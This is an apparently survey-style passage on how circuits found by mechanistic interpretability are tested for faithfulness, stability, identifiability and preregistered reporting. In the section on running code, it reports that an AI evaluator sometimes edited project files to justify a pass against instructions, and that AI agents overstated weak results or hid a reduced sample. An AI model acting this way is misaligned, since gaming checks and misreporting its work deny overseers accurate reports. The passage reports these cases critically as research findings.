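Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a known answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads and checked whether it was smaller for heads that the agent had grouped together than for heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

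This test can show that a group contains unlike heads, but it can't show whether the description of their shared function is right. Exchanging two heads that hardly affect the output will also change little, so a small change isn't always evidence of a shared function.

### Checking for circuits that exploit a reward

When a search method optimises a score directly, it may find circuits that exploit flaws in that score. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small and tested its circuits for this problem. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. After each removal, its reward is the change in this quantity:

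w × (1 − k/3,000) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges left, f is the faithfulness based on KL divergence, τ is the target for f, and w and λ are weights. The policy gains by removing edges as long as faithfulness stays above the target, and pays a large penalty when it falls below. A circuit can therefore earn a high reward without being the model's real mechanism, and Khadka uses three checks to look for such circuits:

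- **Recovery.** Does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers identified?
- **Necessity.** Does ablating the circuit in the full model destroy the behaviour?
- **Comparison with random subgraphs.** Does a random circuit with the same number of edges also score well?

After training on 12 behaviours, the policy found circuits for seven new ones without further training. For the six with a published circuit, it recovered 42 of the 44 named components. Ablating the circuits removed almost all of the behaviour, and the random subgraphs had a faithfulness of 0.00 every time.

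These results rule out the simplest ways to game the score. A circuit that avoids all the known components would fail the recovery check. A circuit that can produce the behaviour on its own, but that the model doesn't depend on, should fail the necessity check. If the score rewarded any circuit of the right size, the random circuits would also have scored well.

These results are weaker evidence that the circuits are correct. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, enough to involve many of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers, so including a handful of named ones is not a demanding test. Recovery also has the weaknesses of any check against a published circuit, and it could not be measured for the country–capital task, which has no published sparse circuit. Removing hundreds of important edges can break a model whether or not they form the right circuit.

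The random subgraphs are also easy to beat, because a few hundred random edges will seldom include all the connections that nearly every task needs. Shi and colleagues set a harder standard by using random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. Geng and colleagues exchange a few components, which tests whether a score distinguishes a good circuit from a nearly correct one. Khadka's study used only 20 prompt pairs per behaviour, so testing its circuits on new prompts would also be valuable.

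### The worst case instead of the average

Even when the true circuit is unknown, researchers know what the full model does on a prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used this to look for the prompts on which published circuits fail most. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and calculated the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all one million pairs.

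The corrupted prompts could differ from the clean ones in details unrelated to the task, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence. A second test kept those details the same, as the original studies did.

| Circuit | Unmatched prompts: average | Unmatched prompts: worst | Matched prompts: average | Matched prompts: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
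| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching the prompts greatly lowered the averages, but the worst cases for IOI and docstring were still severe. One matched sentence began with Stephen and Jacob at a house and ended "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model chose "Stephen", but the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob". A reader could not detect this error from an average of 0.59.

The worst cases can also suggest what a circuit lacks. Six of the ten worst unmatched IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the circuit also did especially poorly with these objects in a wider analysis. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't test this. The other four pairs, including the worst, involved a basketball.

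Some failures come from the replacement values as much as from the circuit. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs used the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. This shows that components outside the circuit can carry strong information about parameter names, but the circuit might do much better with a different corrupted prompt.

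The greater-than circuit did best. Its worst unmatched cases combined a late start year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. The circuit's top answer was still the same as the model's in all ten of these cases.

One bad case refutes the claim that a circuit matches the model on every prompt, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculated how many samples are needed to put a limit on the mismatch for most prompts. If 1,282 independent samples are sorted from smallest to largest mismatch, the value 96% of the way up the list has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. One prompt in 20 could still be worse than that, and the limit applies only to prompts from the same source as the samples. Their IOI sentences used only eight objects,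 so the limit doesn't cover sentences with other objects.

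## Would a repeated study find the same circuit?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept each published circuit fixed and changed the prompts they tested it on. A team repeating a full study would also rerun the search, which might return different edges. They might draw other sentences from the same templates, phrase the task differently, or use other software settings. Even if they keep all of this the same, the circuit may fit some prompts much better than others.

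### Measuring the overlap

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Hanna and colleagues used the same measure for components. Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges contain 140 different edges, so they score 60/140, or 0.43. The index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.5, and two random circuits that each contain half of a model's edges score about 0.33.

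Researchers can use bootstrap resampling to estimate how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts in their dataset. They draw prompts from it at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. They repeat the circuit search on many such datasets to imitate collecting new data each time.

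### New prompts and new settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their data 100 times and used EAP-IG to find a circuit each time. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

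| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
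| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small mean little, because EAP-IG's circuit for that task had a single edge.

Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because it is meant to imitate them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust, but new datasets bring sampling noise too. The circuits also differed in quality. In Llama on IOI, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under bootstrapping and on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way. Instability in circuits that disagree with the model so often is also weaker evidence about circuits that work well.

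Changing the settings could replace most of a circuit. On the greater-than task in Llama-Instruct, EAP-IG returned 28 edges with mean ablation and summed scores, and 10 edges with corrupted-prompt values and median scores. The two circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet their outputs differed from the full model's on similar shares of prompts (19% and 20%).

When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, their 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge, from MLP layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and the edge from MLP layer 9 to layer 10 appeared in 89.1%. The original greater-than study found that these layers raise the logits of later years. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when circuits share a stable core, if their other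 edges vary.

Much of the instability starts with variation in the effects of single edges. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt, without approximation, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then includes or excludes each edge based on its score, so a small change near the cut-off can swap one edge for another.

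They recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, along with the variation in how often the circuit disagrees with the model. They also recommend repeating the search with other settings and corruptions. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. One threshold is unlikely to suit circuits of every size, though. Two circuits of 100 edges can exceed 0.8 by sharing 89 edges, but two circuits of seven edges must be identical, because a single different edge lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75.

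According to the plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, two researchers studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions. The experiments show that they could easily report different edges, but the study didn't test whether their explanations would also differ.

### A steadier estimate of each edge

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces part of the resampling problem to how EAP-IG estimates an edge's effect. EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the two inputs, giving every blend the same weight even if the activation hardly changes at some of them.

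Suppose an activation rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 2 on the clean one. The logit difference is three times the activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays at 3. Over five steps from the corrupted input to the clean one, the activation rises by 0.25 in each of the first four and by 1 in the last. The gradient is 3 in the first four steps and 0 in the last, so it averages 2.4. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the total change in activation, 2, and gets 4.8, although the true effect is 3.

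The study's own method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds up the results, which gives 4 × 3 × 0.25 + 0 × 1 = 3. The researchers prove that when the effects of edges simply add together, CEAP always ranks the edges correctly, while EAP-IG may not.

One study compared CEAP and EAP-IG in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. To test repeatability, it drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. The paper points out that both methods measure edges along a path between two intact runs, and the model leaves that path once everything outside the circuit is ablated.

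### Rephrased prompts

A better estimate won't make two studies find the same circuit if they use different phrasings and the model handles those phrasings differently. To test for this, the same researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also varied by template on IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

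This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Their overlap may be high because they averaged edge scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual phrasings.

A circuit found on one template can also fail on another. The researchers took a circuit of 712 edges found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent", whose own circuit had 754 edges. The Jaccard index between the two sets of edges was 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The right form led by 7 points with that prompt's own circuit, but the wrong form led by 22 points with the borrowed one. The researchers describe the borrowed circuit as pushing the output the wrong way. To establish this, they would also need to report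 the corrupted run's score, because the circuit may only have failed to restore the output from its corrupted value.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* questions whether anyone can find one circuit for a whole task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. The conference abstract calls finding one impossible, while the paper says it may be challenging. The evidence better supports the paper's wording, since the experiments show that circuits differ between templates but not that new templates will keep producing new circuits.

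They also tested whether models trained with most of their weights at zero use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.34 in the model with the fewest non-zero weights and 0.37–0.38 in ordinary models. On a second coding task, the figures were 0.45 and 0.39–0.42. Greater sparsity raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for different purposes rather than merging their circuits for one task.

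### Differences between single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents the variation in scores between prompts, which Miller and colleagues had found for the IOI circuit, as less worrying. It measures unfaithfulness, the distance of a circuit's normalised faithfulness from 1. On one subject–verb prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. Scores still varied when the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts wasn't the main cause.

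The extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed between the clean and corrupted versions, which made the denominator tiny. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

The division explains only part of this. On prompts with a strong effect, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while minor edges contribute only a little more. The researchers call this selective contribution scaling. As a result, a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of the total when the effect is weak.

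They conclude that the variation is largely benign. That is convincing for the extreme ratios but not for every failure on a single prompt. For example, the IOI circuit's output strongly favored "Jacob" where the full model's output was "Stephen", and no small denominator was involved.

### Different edges, similar performance

If two searches return different edges, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found two versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

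They grouped words into four ranges by frequency in the Pythia models' training data, matching the ranges for word length. A fifth set mixed the ranges in proportion to natural frequency. The rule for the right answer was the same in every set. For each set, they ran ACDC three times on fresh prompts in each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In every model, circuits from the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits from different ranges. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within the same range and 0.366 across different ranges. The difference was statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

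The circuits' performance suggests otherwise. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own range and 86% on the others. In some conditions, only 21% of edges appeared in all three repeated searches, but the circuits did about equally well on one another's prompts. The edges common to all five sets also included a disproportionate share of the attention heads known to copy, and in Pythia-1B they included every induction head.

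Other results fit less well with the idea of a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That is plausible, but it means some of the extra edges matter for rare words. The asymmetry reversed in four of the five models when the researchers repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, so it isn't a general effect of word frequency.

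Their main test started with the edges common to all five sets and added edges they describe as specific to one range. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that range and by 0.733 on the others. But the 0.756 gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the common edges alone and the complete circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one set contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several sets shared, which makes the gain on the other ranges less surprising.

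Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Overlap averaged 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

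This control makes the negative result for word frequency much stronger, although a difference between two rules is easier to detect than a subtle variation on one rule. The study supports the claim that different edges alone are poor evidence of different mechanisms. Its title, "Many Circuits, One Mechanism", is a stronger claim, but circuits that perform equally well could still compute the answer in different ways.

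### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Researchers can miss such differences if their test keeps more edges than the search selected. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the selected edges. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and the circuit contains two of them, the source-level test keeps all 50.

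Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all five sets. Accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where the edge-level score was only about 12%. Most of this small core's source-level performance came from connections outside it, so the source-level score alone would make the core look nearly sufficient.

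Keeping extra edges doesn't always raise the score, since the IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads.

### Several valid explanations

More data would remove some of this variation. Suppose one edge has an average effect of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, and a second edge has an average effect of 0.49. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the first average is 0.025, so the search will often rank the two edges in the wrong order. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0025, and the ranking will usually be right. More prompts won't correct a systematic error, such as EAP's failure to detect an effect where the gradient is zero.

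More prompts also won't show which circuit is correct if several meet the criteria equally well. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, a search on a huge dataset might choose the same one every time, because its score is slightly higher or because the program tests it last. The result would be repeatable, but a circuit with the other edge could be just as valid. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data can't determine it uniquely.

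Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two simple algorithms for XOR use different intermediate steps:

| Inputs A and B | First algorithm: "A or B" | First algorithm: "not both" | Second algorithm: "A but not B" | Second algorithm: "B but not A" | XOR |
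|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm outputs 1 when both of its steps are 1, and the second when either of its steps is 1.

This one network contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were also 159 ways to match the steps of the two algorithms to groups of neurons with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. Standard tests therefore couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

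The count of 85 may overstate how much the circuits differ, because some could differ only by connections that have no effect. Requiring the smallest circuit would remove those connections. But the two algorithms differ on what the network computes on the way to the answer, and a rule about size might not decide between them.

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model, so it is harder to tell whether the same ambiguity exists there. Méloux and colleagues say the instability they measured in 2026 is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three causes: noise in the search, several small circuits that all pass the test, and redundant routes in the model itself. They found direct evidence of noise. They say researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits to show that the model has redundant routes.

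### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

Scientists often accept several explanations of one thing, for example when they describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this reason for accepting several circuits by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. They still consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. On that view, any of the 85 circuits is acceptable if they all predict the output correctly.

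The reply holds for prediction if the new inputs resemble those used to test the circuits. Two circuits that agree on one template may disagree on another, as the circuit from the sentence about senators did.

Control is more demanding. One working route may be enough to strengthen a behaviour, but removing the behaviour requires finding every route. Otherwise the model can use another, much as GPT-2 small does when researchers ablate its Name Mover Heads. A list of several valid circuits is therefore more useful for removing a behaviour than any one of them.

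The pragmatic reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually runs. For that goal, Méloux and colleagues discuss using stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

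## What should be fixed in advance and reported?

A circuit that passes several tests is more convincing if the researchers chose the tests before seeing the results and reported every one they ran. They also have to explain why passing those tests supports their account of the model over others. The audit by Lin and Liu suggests that papers often leave this explanation out.

### Why a score needs stated assumptions

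Lin and Liu borrow the idea of identification from economics. Data and a set of assumptions identify a causal effect when together they leave only one possible answer. Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. The course may have raised their pay, or more ambitious people may have signed up for it. If a lottery decided who got a place, ambition can't explain the difference, so the comparison identifies the effect of the course.

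Ablating an attention head may disrupt later components. Researchers who claim that the head normally computes the answer have to rule out this disruption or state that they are assuming it didn't happen.

Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten papers on circuits, learned features, causal abstraction and probing:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a section of their own? | 0 | 6 (discussed elsewhere) | 4 |
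| Does it include a test that could show an assumption to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separating the two? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that separated validation from identification were both about how such scores can fail. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading directions.

One person coded the ten papers, and some of the coding is open to dispute. The coder recorded no test in Wang and colleagues' IOI study that could have counted against its assumptions, but the study's completeness test could have, and the greedy version of that test did. The coder also recorded that the study never engaged with the worry about parallel routes, although it discovered the Backup Name Mover Heads.

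In an extension to 30 papers, two people independently assessed each paper using its title, abstract and publication details. They found no dedicated section in any of them, but an abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the main text has one. Their agreement was also low on some questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a validation score in their place. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score this way, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. The audit is mainly good evidence that the omission occurs in influential work.

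Their remedy is a disclosure rule with five parts. A paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal
2. name the strategy that identifies the effect
3. list the assumptions, with reasons to believe each one
4. for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

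For the IOI study, the list would include the assumption that patching doesn't activate a dormant route. The backup heads violate this assumption, so under the rule the paper would have to explain how the violation affects any claim that a particular head is necessary.

The rule adds little work and would make gaps in an argument easier to find, but it wouldn't stop researchers from trying ten metrics and reporting the best one.

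### Committing to a prediction

Preregistration deals with that problem more directly. Researchers file a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they run the study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends learning from psychology, where researchers adopted the practice after finding that questionable methods had produced many false positives. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI conferences and journals don't require it. It also cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, but still recommended it.

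In 2026, Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure for interpretability called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it on models that played no part in developing the hypothesis.
2. **Intervene.** Alter the mechanism directly, with controls, and check whether larger alterations have larger effects.
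3. **Validate.** Check whether the claim holds in a new setting without readjusting anything.

Bugaud tried this on one mechanism in small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. On 300 fresh networks, the registered prediction had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. All 393 controlled alterations to the weights were disruptive, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds. This is the most reassuring result because it shows that the procedure can reject a claim.

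The first stage is hard to copy in most circuit studies. Researchers can train hundreds of tiny networks, but a claim about the IOI circuit concerns one particular model. Researchers studying a single model can instead register a prediction about new prompts, though this supports a narrower claim.

A registered plan should also describe the work that led to it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* includes a template for researchers to report how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is often a normal part of designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it. Researchers studying circuits could likewise list the metrics, ablations and corruptions they tried.

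Researchers should also label each result to show whether they planned the analysis in advance. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values inside language models, marks each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or one whose decision rule the researchers wrote after the main study but before seeing the result. It lists disappointing outcomes as well as successes. One preregistered test showed a gain of 6.4 percentage points, which the study calls "unclear" because the threshold was 8.25.

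Mahale preregistered a study of IOI, fixing the thresholds and drafting an abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of every departure from the plan. One of the seven search methods crashed on every run, so Mahale excluded it and reported the exclusion.

Even so, one of the planned comparisons misleadingly made the search results look less stable than chance. Two combinations of settings led to different statements about the circuit 73.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer, so all such circuits lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. The plan prevented Mahale from quietly dropping the first comparison, but a further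 analysis was needed to show what was wrong with it.

### Running the code and reviewing in public

A study's code may not carry out the experiment that its plan and paper describe. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that reads a study, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. It then checks whether the findings extend to new data or models. It was tested on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

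The evaluator agreed with human judges on more than 80% of checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the judges had found and reported 51 that they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator had only the written report, or could read the code but not run it. Human judges took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the evaluator usually took less than about an hour.

Some of the failures would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions. In one AI agent's replication of the IOI study, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly preferred the wrong name, yet the agent wrote that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Another agent reported a main score of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The score on the full dataset was 0.72.

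The trial has some weaknesses. Three of the researchers were the human judges, and each project had only one judge. The evaluator ran three times, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any run, so some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Rerunning the code can confirm that a score is 0.87, but not that it was the right score to calculate.

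Lan and colleagues propose continuous public review to catch such problems. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, link each claim to its supporting evidence, and gradually turn recurring advice into guidelines. Such useful findings already exist but are easy to miss. For example, someone reported in a forum comment that causal scrubbing recovered only a fraction of the IOI circuit's original logit difference.

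They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors reproduce the results and find no problem with the corrupted prompts. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. The probability of "urgent" had risen because of other changes in the output.

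Lan and colleagues haven't yet tested the platform with users. It would depend on unpaid checking that brings people little credit. The researchers hope to encourage this checking with public records of each person's reviews and partial results.

### A plan for an IOI-style study

These proposals address different failures, so one study can combine them. Suppose researchers have explored GPT-2 small freely and now want to claim that a particular circuit is enough for the model to prefer the right name. Before the final test, they could fix the following. The numbers are examples.

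| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | normalised faithfulness, calculated from the average logit difference, with the fully ablated model at 0 and the intact model at 1 |
| Ablation | replace every edge outside the circuit, at every position, with its value on a three-name sentence from the same template |
| Size limit | 1,000 edges |
| Discovery prompts | ten sentence templates and one set of names |
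| Test prompts | 1,000 sentences from five other templates, with new names |
| Random baselines | 100 random circuits of the same size, and 100 copies of the circuit with a fifth of its edges exchanged at random |
| Passing result | the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.80, and the circuit beats at least 95 circuits in each baseline |
| Failing result | the whole interval is below 0.80, or the circuit beats fewer than 95 circuits in either baseline |
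| Secondary metrics | each name's logit, KL divergence, agreement with the model's right and wrong answers, results under mean ablation, and scores for each template |

Any other result counts as unclear. The researchers can compute the confidence interval by bootstrapping over the test prompts. They report all secondary metrics whatever the outcome, but don't use them to turn a failure into a pass.

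Suppose the circuit scores 0.86, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.89. It beats all 100 random circuits but only 71 of the altered copies. The claim therefore fails under the plan. Some circuit of this kind seems sufficient, but many of the chosen edges could be swapped for others without lowering the score. If the circuit beats 97 copies under mean ablation, the researchers can report that as a lead for a new study with new prompts, whereas without the plan they might have made it the main result.

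The number of test prompts also needs a reason. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple formula for any score that lies between 0 and 1 on each prompt:

number of prompts ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Researchers need 738 prompts to estimate how often the circuit and the model choose the same name, within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence. The formula assumes independent prompts, so the estimate applies to new sentences from the same templates but not to new templates. Agreement on the model's mistakes needs separate planning, because GPT-2 small gets only about 0.7% of IOI sentences wrong. Finding 738 mistakes would take roughly 105,000 sentences.

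Researchers who use this formula have to choose the number of prompts in advance. If they check the score every hundred prompts and stop when it looks good, the circuit is more likely to pass by chance. Asiaee offers other intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the score, and recommends correcting for the number of circuits compared when they pick the best one.

Asiaee's results also show that even a very precise score can't show that a circuit is complete. In a test that restored parts of the IOI circuit in corrupted runs, it took 102 prompts to establish that 13 heads gave an average recovery of at least 0.90. It took 110 to establish the same for the three Name Mover Heads alone. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

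The plan would therefore also need Lin and Liu's list of assumptions. The researchers could also register a replication before running it, as Mahale did for Pythia-160M. Finally, they would publish code that recalculates every reported number from the raw results.

### Objections to fixed plans

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for at the start of an interpretability project, so fixing the unit of explanation too early could make them miss the mechanism. Hu and colleagues argue that the choice of unit is a hypothesis. They cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change. Researchers who required the same attention heads at every checkpoint would then reject a correct account. Hu and colleagues recommend returning to the same questions as evidence comes in instead of following a fixed checklist.

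This is a good argument for leaving exploration unrestricted. It doesn't apply to the final test, because by then the researchers have chosen a claim. If the results suggest a better claim, they can test it on new prompts. The main drawback of a plan is the time it takes, and for a small exploratory paper it may be more sensible to skip the plan and describe the findings as exploratory.

Preregistration is also easy to fake when the experiment takes minutes. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, run the test privately and then register a plan that the result already satisfies. The date on the plan shows only that it came before the reported run. Researchers could reduce this risk by registering the plan, freezing the circuit and then asking someone outside the team to write the test templates.

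A shared standard would make studies easier to compare, but no metric suits every task, as the greater-than task showed. People can also learn to satisfy a standard without improving their explanations. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores can rise without any change in the explanation or the model's predictions.

For documents that companies file with regulators, Mahale proposes that the company list every combination of settings a competent analyst could defend, instead of choosing one correct setting, and report how many of them lead to the same statement. For IOI, the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the results, while even the most lenient version of the rule requires 80%. But the company writes the list, so it could raise the percentage by leaving out settings that lead to other statements. All the settings could also agree on a wrong statement.

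In response to worries about rigid standards, Lan and colleagues ask for minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu likewise accept that authors could fill an assumptions section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for tests that could have failed. Reviewers need enough time and expertise to do this.

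Researchers also have to define a variable before they test a hypothesis about it, because statistics can't determine what the variable means. If they want to test whether a head makes a model "truthful", for example, that could mean stating facts correctly, admitting uncertainty, or repeating what the prompt says. Each definition leads to a different hypothesis, and a confidence interval calculated for one doesn't apply to the others. Even with more detailed interventions, someone still has to judge whether altering a feature changed the model's truthfulness or only made it sound more cautious.

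This matters less for IOI, where anyone can check which name is the indirect object, than for refusal, honesty and other behaviours without an agreed definition. For those, researchers should write a definition in plain language, have people apply it to a sample of outputs, and publish the instructions with the labels. Other researchers can then repeat the labelling and see where they disagree, which they couldn't do with the code alone.
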